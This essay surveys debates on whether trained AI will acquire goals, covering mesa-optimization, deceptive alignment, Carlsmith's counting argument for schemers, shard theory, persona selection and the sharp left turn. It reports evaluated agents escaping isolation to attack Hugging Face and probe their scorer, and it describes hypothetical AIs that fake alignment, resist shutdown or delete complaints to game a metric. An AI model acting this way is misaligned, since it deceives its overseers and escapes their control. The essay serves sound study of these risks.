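Russell's robot has a goal because he wrote one into the model. In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, discussed in an online chat whether a system could become extremely capable without acquiring any goals in the world. Their discussion became the first of the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

Ngo thought AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less "agentic", a word he admitted was vague. A system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. He imagined training an AI to prove theorems until it far surpassed every mathematician, and saw no reason it should have goals outside mathematics. He thought GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before, was some evidence for his view, because it could do various reasoning tasks without being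 very agentic.

Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much different abilities have in common. A system trained to drive red cars very well, for example, will also be able to drive blue ones. In his view, solving hard problems involves searching through possible actions for one whose result scores highly, whether the result is a proof or a factory. Humans do mathematics with brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other humans. He expected that a system able to find very deep proofs would have much of what it needs to make tools and manipulate people.

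Yudkowsky's comparison with driving cars explains what he meant, but it can't settle the dispute, because Ngo doubted that proving theorems and taking over the world are as similar as driving a red car and driving a blue one. The comparison is also about ability, and a system might be able to manipulate people without having any tendency to do so. Yudkowsky said elsewhere in the conversation that every output affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. This is a reason to fear what a powerful system might produce, but it doesn't show that the system would have a goal beyond its task.

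They agreed on more than their general outlooks would suggest. Yudkowsky thought it possible for a "shallow" mind to prove one theorem a little beyond human reach by combining a huge memory of proof patterns with a very deep search. He thought an AI about as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he worried more about one at Einstein's level. He also thought adding more layers to models like GPT-3 would probably not be enough for true general intelligence, because they relied on so many shallow patterns.

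Ngo asked how far above human level a system could get before it wanted to take over. He argued that human brains had evolved to survive and compete for status, with hardly any selection for doing science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that equals Einstein at science than one that equals him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that anyone who didn't know what the two abilities had in common would overestimate the gap. When Ngo asked what they had in common, Yudkowsky said that he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

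Much of the urgency came from Yudkowsky's view that the first advanced AI would have to stop everyone else from building a deadly one, within three months to two years. As a stand-in for such an act, he described tiny self-replicating machines that would melt all the specialised chips used for AI. He thought an AI that only proved theorems would be little help unless someone found a way to save the world with a proof. Ngo hoped instead that moderately superhuman systems could help make later ones safe. This plan required a less powerful system, but Yudkowsky considered it even more dangerous, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

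### How much pursuit of goals is too much?

Grace's 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examined weaknesses in a position she had partly defended the year before. She argued that "goal-directed" can mean different things at different steps of the argument. Businesses will pay for systems that can carry out a task sensibly, such as booking a trip or running a warehouse. The argument for disaster needs a system with a relentless drive to control the universe, and demand for systems that do tasks sensibly doesn't show that anyone will get one like that.

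Grace also argued that the pressure towards coherence is finite, so it would change a given system at some limited rate. In her view, nobody can tell whether it will cause a disaster within any particular period without at least a rough idea of that rate and of how close to a perfect maximizer a system must be before it becomes catastrophic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rock scores 0 for goal-directedness, a perfect maximizer scores 100, and disaster becomes likely at 80. If an AI starts at 30 and gains two points a year, people have 25 years to notice and respond. At 20 points a year, they have two and a half. The coherence argument implies that the score will rise, but not how fast it will rise or what score is dangerous. The threshold may also be lower for a more powerful system, which could do great harm before it became very consistent.

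### What AI agents have done since

People now give AI agents long tasks and use reinforcement learning to reward them for succeeding. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

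The incident fits Russell's argument well, since the agents did not need a built-in drive for power to attack a company that had something useful for their task. LeCun had trusted people to include safeguards and repair those that failed. In this case the isolation failed, and the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026). OpenAI did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, and then moved to contain them. Drexler's bounded services look harder to keep bounded, because the agents went far outside the limited task they were given in the evaluation.

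The evidence is more mixed for Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo had said he would be much less optimistic if models could learn to reason only after training on tasks in complex environments. Models first learned a good deal of reasoning from text, as he had hoped, and developers then used reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning and turn them into agents. Developers chose to build AI this way, so the outcome doesn't show that Ngo's unworldly theorem-prover is impossible. But if the most useful systems are agents, Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on the theorem-prover being impossible.

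One defender of the coherence argument cited the break-in against Shah. The defender argued that training that grades results will weed out an agent that runs in circles, even if that is what the agent wants, so the odd utility functions in Shah's examples would not survive. A critic replied that the argument is good but depends on developers training AI to care about results. Shah had said all along that the case for danger needed a premise of that kind.

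How close these agents come to having a single goal is less clear. Around 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack, though some may have had no opportunity. Understanding a scorer is also a much narrower aim than filling the universe with paperclips, and the agents may have pursued it only during the evaluation. Researchers have begun to measure how consistent models are, but Grace's threshold is still unknown.

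Developers can also train an agent to care about how it gets its results. Suppose a trading agent can earn $10 million honestly or $15 million by fraud. An agent that ranks outcomes only by the final balance will choose fraud, while one that ranks every history containing fraud below every history without it will trade honestly. Both agents have consistent utility functions, and neither will fall for a money pump. The second is close to Carlsmith's AI that rejects "rogue" options. Its developers would have to train it to reject fraud even when fraud pays best and nobody is likely to find out.

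## Does training leave the goal to chance? Counting arguments and their critics since 2019

Developers can penalize an AI system when they catch it cheating, but they can't write the goal "never cheat" directly into it. A modern AI system is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters, then repeats two steps many thousands of times: it scores what the network does and changes the parameters slightly in whatever direction improves the score. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but any goal the network comes to pursue is a by-product of getting good scores.

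Bostrom could ask what goal a competent designer would want to give a machine, but for a trained system one also has to ask which goal it would end up with when many different goals would have earned it the same score in training.

### What training rewards and what the system pursues

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). MIRI supported the research, and Stuart Armstrong, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord of FHI commented on drafts.

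Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Most networks that classify images aren't optimizers either. A network that has to solve harder tasks might learn to plan, however, because planning helps it score well. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word for "below". There would then be two optimizers, with gradient descent searching for parameters that score well on the "base objective" and the network searching for plans that score well on its own "mesa-objective".

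Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π for a policy, and suppose that the network plans perfectly. Then

π_θ = the policy with the highest expected *O*_mesa, given the parameters θ

θ* = the parameters for which π_θ has the highest expected *O*_base.

Training searches for the parameters, θ*, whose policy scores highest. The network's own objective, *O*_mesa, affects the score only through the network's behaviour, so two networks with different objectives and the same behaviour get the same score.

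Suppose a network earns a point whenever it reaches a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. A network that seeks doors and a network that seeks red things will both score perfectly. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the network that seeks red things will reach a red object just as skilfully as the other reaches a door.

Learning more can also make a system behave worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. This example runs against Loosemore's expectation that better understanding would prevent disasters, because the robot was useful only while it held a false belief.

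The most worrying possibility in their paper is deceptive alignment, in which a network earns its rewards only to serve some other goal. Bensinger's AI, which pleases its trainers so that it can calculate pi, is an example. Training such a network with doors of every colour wouldn't help, because it would go to any door its trainers wanted.

They also made a counting argument. If training can't distinguish between many objectives, a network could have any of the unintended ones and still perform well. They concluded that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have an unintended objective. "Most" here refers to possible mesa-optimizers, and concluding that training will probably produce one of these requires a further step. Earlier in the argument, they assumed that an internal search would give a network a coherent objective, and they said this needed more work.

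### Carlsmith's count

The fullest statement of the counting argument is in Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He assumes that training has already produced an AI that has goals and understands that it is in training. Suppose that it earns rewards for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training scores it. The argument then has four steps:

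1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, or something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness, and it scores well because that helps it gain power.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
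4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second step relies on instrumental convergence, and usually on goal preservation as well. In the standard story, the AI scores well so that training won't change its goal. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work. Training keeps adjusting a network even when it performs well, and a schemer would behave the same whether it wanted paperclips or staples, so nothing would stop its goal from drifting.

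He doesn't accept the fourth step as it stands either. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet factories build cars, so a count means little until we know how strongly the process selects. He imagines 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well. If one step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would cancel that ratio, and training a large model may take more than a million. But these steps help only if something in training works against schemers. A perfect schemer gives no wrong answers to penalize, so the selection would have to come from something else, such as pressure against the extra thinking that scheming takes.

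Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a looser version that he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that there seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't produce one. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Bob may prefer Mexican food, so the odds aren't ten to one, but the numbers still seem relevant. By contrast, Carlsmith gives no serious weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since only one peculiar goal leads to that.

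He admits that the hazy version is unprincipled. Overall, he puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

### The same argument about memorizing

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope answered Carlsmith on the AI Optimists blog in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They use his reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false.

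A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. For example, there are 100 ways to pair two single-digit numbers for addition, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. If a network has learned the right answers to 90 of these questions, there are 19^10, or about six trillion, ways to answer the other ten. Only one of them gets all ten right, and only about one in 12,000 gets at least half right. If training picked at random among all the ways of answering that fit the 90 examples, the network would almost certainly fail on the rest.

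Belrose and Pope discuss an experiment in four-digit addition, in which a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to fit those 992 problems has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that gets at least half of the other problems right was too small for their software to calculate. The network still learned to answer new problems. By a counting argument, larger networks should also do worse because they can represent more wrong answers, but they usually do better.

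Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can fit their training data and still fail on new data. They rewarded networks for failing on new data, and the resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Many of them had parameters close to those of a normal network that got 98.5% of new examples right, so ordinary training ends up at a good network even though it passes through a region full of bad ones.

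Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. They reject the rule and think there is little reason left to expect scheming without it, so they put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The comparison shows that the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument is invalid, but it gives much less support to the figure of 0.1%. Researchers know that training avoids overfitting because overfitted networks fail when tested on new data. A schemer would pass the same test, since it gives good answers for as long as it expects to benefit from doing so. Neural networks' success on new examples therefore shows that their abilities generalize, but it is much weaker evidence of why they behave as they do.

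Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob. Suppose Bob went golfing last week, although his town has far more cinemas than golf courses. This shows that counting his options can mislead us about Bob, but we still don't know whether he likes Chinese food. To be reassured about scheming, Carlsmith wants evidence that whatever leads training away from overfitting also leads it away from schemers.

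### What to count

Evan Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, thought Belrose and Pope were wrong to count functions, meaning complete lists of questions and answers. Training selects parameters, and many different parameter settings can produce the same function. Simple functions tend to have more such settings than complicated ones.

In a toy case, counting programs instead of functions reverses the result. Suppose every program is 20 bits long, and the rule "add the two numbers" takes up five of them. The other 15 can be anything, so 2^15, or 32,768, programs follow the rule. Suppose also that there are 1,000 ways to memorize the examples and answer at random elsewhere, each of which takes 18 bits. Four programs implement each of these, for a total of 4,000. The functions that memorize outnumber addition by 1,000 to one, but the programs that add outnumber those that memorize by about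 eight to one. Counting programs can therefore lead us to predict that networks will generalize.

A bias toward simplicity might also predict schemers. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same point. A description of an AI whose goal is helpfulness needs some bits to specify helpfulness. A description that leaves the goal blank is shorter, and the AI would then pursue whatever goal the remaining bits happened to specify. If the AI is clever enough to scheme, any such goal would lead it to give the right answers in training. One reader had rated the essay highly, at +9, for its point about overfitting, but lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

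The reader still wasn't sure what counting goals adds if we weight them by simplicity. The reader also thought "many goals fit the training" was a poor general objection to deep learning, which often generalizes the way people want. For example, assistants whose training examples of following instructions were all in English also follow instructions in other languages. In one experiment, an agent playing a video game learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. Byrnes answered that such agents are far too simple to scheme. He agreed that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if something else prevents AI systems from scheming.

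Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simplicity would favour a schemer. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model. But a schemer can't save even this much, because it also has to understand honesty to deceive people about it. It saves only the space needed to connect the concept to its motives. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so this saving should be tiny.

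He also doubts what the simplicity argument predicts. On that argument, a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal.

Scheming also takes extra thought. The AI has to work out that good scores serve its goal, and keep checking whether it is safe to stop pretending. Carlsmith imagines a network that performs at most 10,000 steps in a row for each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along. That is 0.1% of its steps, a thousand times the share of its parameters it could save by not storing a concept. He calls this a toy calculation, since nobody knows how to weigh parameters against steps, but it leads him to think that this extra thinking counts against schemers overall.

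Pressure to think quickly can also favour unintended goals that involve no scheming. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network can save time by valuing a stand-in for what training rewards. A robot that simply likes sweeping doesn't have to work out each time that sweeping leads to a clean floor. The same pressure may therefore make schemers less likely and crude stand-in goals more likely.

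Belrose and Pope add that deep networks behave much like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning. They also say that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it detects a subtle sign that it could escape. These are the right kind of reasons, because they are about how training works. But the argument from shallow networks is now weaker, because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so no longer have to fit a plan into a single pass through the network. Carlsmith's calculation is also for a single pass.

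### Whether there is one goal to count

Anyone who counts possible goals assumes that an AI has a goal and could have had a different one. Carlsmith describes a common picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever goal is in it. Yudkowsky's formula for an agent fits this picture, since one can replace the utility function and leave everything else unchanged.

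Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce an AI built around an engine that can serve any goal, because such an engine has to hold a lot of knowledge that the AI's actual goal never uses. They see a goal as a description that people give to a pattern of behaviour. In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and summing these up as a goal may or may not be useful.

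They argue that even an explicit objective inside a system might not be its goal in any worrying sense. They imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, then picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it considered an enormous number of plans, it might choose one in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because training on ordinary medical records wouldn't lead the second model to rate blackmail especially well. The program would be useless, but it wouldn't be scheming to prevent lawsuits. The example is convincing for a program that only rates plans, but less so for an agent that is rewarded for results in the world, since blackmail might produce those results.

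Alex Turner had already questioned whether an AI would want its reward. In a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", he argued that reward is a tool for changing a network, and that people mistake it for something the network sees and desires. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but it doesn't automatically have a motive to seize the button, because its training has strengthened computations about trash.

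Turner's argument is a good objection to the idea that a reinforcement learner must want reward by definition, but it doesn't show that no system will want it. If a robot explores enough to press the reward button itself, or if thinking about what the trainer will reward often leads to higher scores, training will strengthen thoughts about reward as well. On Turner's account, whether a system comes to want reward depends on what it was doing and thinking when the reward came.

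Turner and Pope developed the idea into shard theory later that year. A baby happens to get some juice into its mouth, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before. After enough of these events, the child has a "shard", a set of computations that steers it towards juice when juice seems available. Other events build shards for things like playing or pleasing a parent. On this account, values are a collection of shards, each active only in some situations. Turner and Pope expected trained AI systems to develop values in a broadly similar way.

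If they are right, the alternatives in Carlsmith's argument are too simple. A coding assistant might care about passing tests when it writes code and about politeness when it talks to a customer, and have no particular goals for the next century. To become a schemer, it would have to organize these values under one long-term plan. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a model's motives are a disorganized set of habits. If they are, he thinks it would be harder for gradient descent to turn the model into a schemer than to improve the habits it has.

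He is less willing to drop the concept of goals. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, he pointed out that he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will get him there. A planner who can do this has a goal in the ordinary sense, whatever underlies it. An AI that runs long projects will need to plan at least this well. Compromises between shards may also produce more consistent values, much as Grace expected of conflicting preferences. And a mind with many context-bound values can still lack any concern for people. Shard theory makes a single paperclip-like goal look unlikely, but whether an AI's values are good depends on which events formed them.

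### Which space of goals?

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, compares the dispute over counting to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked how likely a random straight line between two points on a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone says how to choose the line, and according to the post, the same is true of a "random" goal.

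One commenter answered that friendly goals will be rare under almost any way of listing goals, unless someone deliberately builds a preference for them into the list. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and gave an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among clever animals because natural selection often favours them. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that favours AI systems that don't kill us. The commenter compared the count to a growing mole, which is a reason to worry even before a doctor has looked at it. The author eventually agreed that counting provides some evidence, which should matter less the further the count is from how people actually train AI.

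Gyges's undated essay *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments to creationists' calculations of the odds that a protein could assemble itself by chance. The protein that lets us see green is about 96% similar to the one for red, so evolution could reach one by modifying the other. Similarly, developers start from human data and existing models and search nearby. Gyges thinks MIRI's case for doom has always depended on the idea of drawing a mind at random from a vast space, which Goertzel had spent years attacking. This is unfair to Hubinger and colleagues, who count only the goals that would survive training. Gyges concedes that careless developers could still reach a disaster step by step.

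In *The behavioral selection model* (2025), researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to replace the count with an account of which motivations training selects. The paper describes an AI as having many motivations that each "vote" for actions. A motivation can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one, and it gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it. When several motivations lead to equally successful behaviour, the outcome depends on "implicit priors", the paper's term for everything else that makes training favour one pattern over another.

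The counting argument came up again in the discussion of the forum version of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Someone objected to the claim that there are, in some sense, vastly more schemers than "fitness-seekers", which want reward or something close to it. They argued that a counting argument is not valid unless it starts from what neural networks are inclined to learn. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different results later, depending on the motive behind it. It also concedes that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives. This omission matters to both sides, because reflection might improve a machine's goals, as Müller and Cannon hoped, but it might also turn a harmless tangle of motives into a single plan.

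### Characters from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a more specific suggestion in *The Persona Selection Model* about what training tends to produce in language models. Like Heylighen's argument, it starts from the human writing that a model learns to predict. To continue a letter from an angry customer or a speech by a fictional detective, the model has to work out what that character would say next. They argue that the model learns to simulate many characters in this way, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, people who talk to an AI assistant are dealing with something roughly like a character in a story that the model is writing.

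*The persona selection model*, a shorter version published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes the Assistant as pure roleplay before the later training begins. That training rewards knowledgeable and helpful answers and discourages harmful ones, but on this view the Assistant remains basically a role the model plays. As evidence, Marks and colleagues discuss how models behave, how they generalize from their training, and how they represent their own behaviour internally. For example, assistants often seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, though nobody explicitly trained them to.

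Training would then start from characters that resemble those in human writing, and few of those want to fill the universe with paperclips. A counting argument should therefore count such characters rather than all the goals that lead to good scores.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose that before the later training, a model is 90% likely to act as a sincere helper, 9% likely to act as a flatterer and 1% likely to act as a schemer who pretends to help. The trainers then reward the model for telling users when they are wrong, which the helper and the schemer always do and the flatterer does one time in ten. If each character's probability rises or falls according to how well it fits the rewarded behaviour, the flatterer drops from 9% to about 1%. The schemer stays at about 1% because it behaves exactly like the helper. The helper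 remains 90 times as likely as the schemer, however much of this training the model gets.

On this account, the training text matters a great deal. It includes decades of stories about machines that deceive their makers, as well as the frauds and crime fiction that already complicate Heylighen's argument. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding good examples of AI characters to the training data. If they are right, developers can influence which goals a model is likely to start with, which they could not do if goals were assigned at random.

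The account doesn't rule out a paperclip maximizer. Luke Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, applied the orthogonality thesis to the simulated characters. He thinks a character's sophistication and preferences can probably vary independently, so a powerful enough model could simulate a brilliant agent with almost any goal if prompted to. The practical question is then which characters training and users bring out.

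It is also unclear how long the account will stay accurate. When developers train agents, rewarding results for long enough could build habits that no character in the text had. The network that plays the Assistant might also have tendencies that the character lacks. Researchers can't settle either question by observing good behaviour, for the reason Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, so they have to look for situations where different motives would lead a model to act differently.

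## The comparison with evolution and the argument over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", 2022 to 2026

If AI assistants start out as characters from human writing, few will want anything very alien. Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien goals anyway, by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people came to want sweet food and sex, and they use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who select AI systems for helpful behaviour will likewise get systems that want something else.

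The comparison with evolution is supposed to show that ordinary training would probably produce capable AI systems with arbitrary goals, whereas the orthogonality thesis implies only that such systems could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument in essays in 2022 and made it central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### What evolution selected for

Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, an organism's success at passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring or by helping relatives have more. A child carries half of its mother's genes, and a niece carries a quarter of her aunt's. So a woman who has two children and enables her sister to raise two extra children passes on as many copies as a woman who just has three children of her own.

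Soares points out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that our ape ancestors knew nothing about genetic fitness. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both habits happened to spread their genes. Humans eventually came to understand genetic fitness and could have started eating and having sex for its sake, but they invented condoms instead.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that giving an AI a perfect scoring rule would not ensure that it wants a high score. His example was natural selection, which worked on one simple quantity that no designer had worded badly, yet did not produce minds that pursue that quantity. The renamed paperclip story is meant to illustrate this inner failure.

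Yudkowsky also thinks the timing should worry us. He treats the rise of modern humans as taking 50,000 years. Farming arrived about 40,000 years in, and people still behaved more or less in ways that spread their genes. Reliable contraception came at the very end, in a burst of new technology. If AI follows the same pattern, it could behave well through most of its development and stop doing so shortly before it becomes powerful enough to kill everyone.

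He gives the example great weight because it is the only observed case of an optimizing process producing a general intelligence. But one case is weak evidence of how often something happens unless evolution and AI training are alike in the ways that matter.

### The "sharp left turn"

Soares expects that an AI will at some point become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology, far beyond anything in its training, and that its good behaviour won't carry over. He calls this the sharp left turn. He doesn't think the AI would have to rewrite its own code, since humans have left chimpanzees far behind without being able to redesign their brains.

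He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, they don't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions correctly. The staff decide that MIRI was wrong about how difficult this would be.

Then one system becomes much more capable. OpenMind had also trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it keeps that habit because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But it stops letting people switch it off, because being off would interfere with almost any goal.

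Soares's explanation starts from the contrast between beliefs and preferences that Bensinger later used against Barnett. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so training keeps pushing a system towards general competence. He compares this competence to a well that capable systems slide into. What a system uses its abilities for is a "free parameter", and he sees no comparable pull towards the goal its makers intended.

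This treats the willingness to be switched off as a correction added to a system that wants something else. If training had made accepting shutdown one of the system's goals, goal preservation would give it a reason to keep that goal as it became more capable. The story of OpenMind therefore assumes that training failed to produce the intended goals, and the argument relies on the comparison with evolution for evidence that this will usually happen.

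A commenter on the essay questioned whether good thinking and the stubborn pursuit of goals must arrive together, even if they share a deep structure. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are also the same thing at a deep level. Someone who knew this before the industrial revolution might have predicted that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. They didn't, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy. In the same way, the commenter argued, AI might far surpass human scientists long before it starts resisting shutdown.

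The prediction is also hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against it, since he expects those before the sharp left turn. He admits that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. He might change his mind if he had a better theory of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain levels of ability without such a turn, though he can't specify the levels.

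Neither he nor Yudkowsky requires an AI to have perfect values. Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carried out a single task big enough to prevent other people from building a deadly AI, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic because no such textbook exists and, in his view, the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

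### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, thinks the comparison tells us roughly nothing about AI. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, put the chance of doom at around 5% and argued that Yudkowsky had matched up the wrong parts of the two processes. Pope distinguishes three levels in any system that learns:

| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
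|---|---|---|
| Rules for how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stored knowledge and habits | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Thinking at a given moment | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Evolution changes the genome, which is on the top level. It can affect what people value only indirectly, by shaping how they learn and what feels rewarding. Each generation has to learn almost everything again. Gradient descent changes the parameters, which are on the middle level and store a system's habits and any values it has. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport by choosing the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

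Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't favour brains that valued it. An AI that learns from human writing, however, will have some concept of human values while developers are still training it.

Pope applies this to the story of ice cream. In Yudkowsky's version, evolution trained humans to want things like honey and gazelle meat, and they behaved differently once they had other options. Pope says that no trained system changed its behaviour. In his account, evolution built reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt, so a modern child who eats ice cream comes to want more. A Stone Age child and a modern child are separate training runs with different data, so they unsurprisingly like different foods. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward AI for bad actions.

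He grants that this isn't easy, since developers often use a second network to score behaviour and don't know exactly what it rewards. Commenters on *My Objections* raised another problem. Developers can withhold rewards only for bad actions that come up in training, and a more capable AI may find new ones. Suppose an AI customer service agent earns rewards when complaints fall, and in training it can reduce them only by solving customers' problems. If it later gains access to the complaints database, it can delete complaints instead. It has never been rewarded for deleting them, but if it wants fewer complaints, it still has a reason to do so.

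Pope's advice would prevent repeated rewards from forming a bad habit. It wouldn't prevent a planner from applying an old goal in a new way, so the goals the agent first learned still matter. His argument implies that developers have a better chance of influencing those goals than evolution had, but it doesn't show how good that chance is.

### Why humans left other animals behind

Soares also uses evolution to argue that AI will become much more capable very suddenly, as humans did. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to culture. Humans pass on some of what they learn. In most other species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, so the species can accumulate knowledge only through slow changes to its genes.

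By his rough calculation, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 reaches the next generation, that leaves about 120,000 updates for each step of evolution. He argues that human abilities grew so quickly because culture passed on learning that had previously been lost.

AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training billions of small ones and deleting them. Pope therefore expects no store of wasted learning that a small improvement could suddenly put to use. He says that repeating evolution's failure, which he compares to using landmines as hubcaps, would require developers to build a learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the process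 supervising it, and leave it alone.

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and the prize prompted a detailed rebuttal, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast by doing AI research or by collecting its own data. His critic replies that these are machine versions of culture, since in both cases learners improve the lessons for the next learners. If thousands of fast AI copies can do the work of human researchers, the speed-up could be enormous whatever its cause.

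The critic also argues that evolution provides some evidence. If humans had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, optimists would have cited this as good news about AI, so the fact that humans don't must be at least slightly bad news.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak this evidence could be. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training usually gives minds the intended goal and that it usually misses. If training usually misses, the chance that humans would end up indifferent to genetic fitness is 90%. If it usually succeeds, the chance is still 60%, because evolution was such a crude training process, for the reasons Pope gives. The human case should then raise this person's confidence that training usually misses from 50% to 60%. The title of Pope's essay overstates his case, but this increase still leaves the person far from MIRI's near-certainty.

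Yudkowsky replied briefly to Pope, remarking that the March post was long and asking for its strongest point. He said that anyone who wanted to engage with his ideas should pick an item from his list instead of an unscripted podcast. One commenter took up the item about genetic fitness, arguing that evolution is not the only known case, because every one of billions of human brains has also learned from a reward system and ended up valuing things other than reward.

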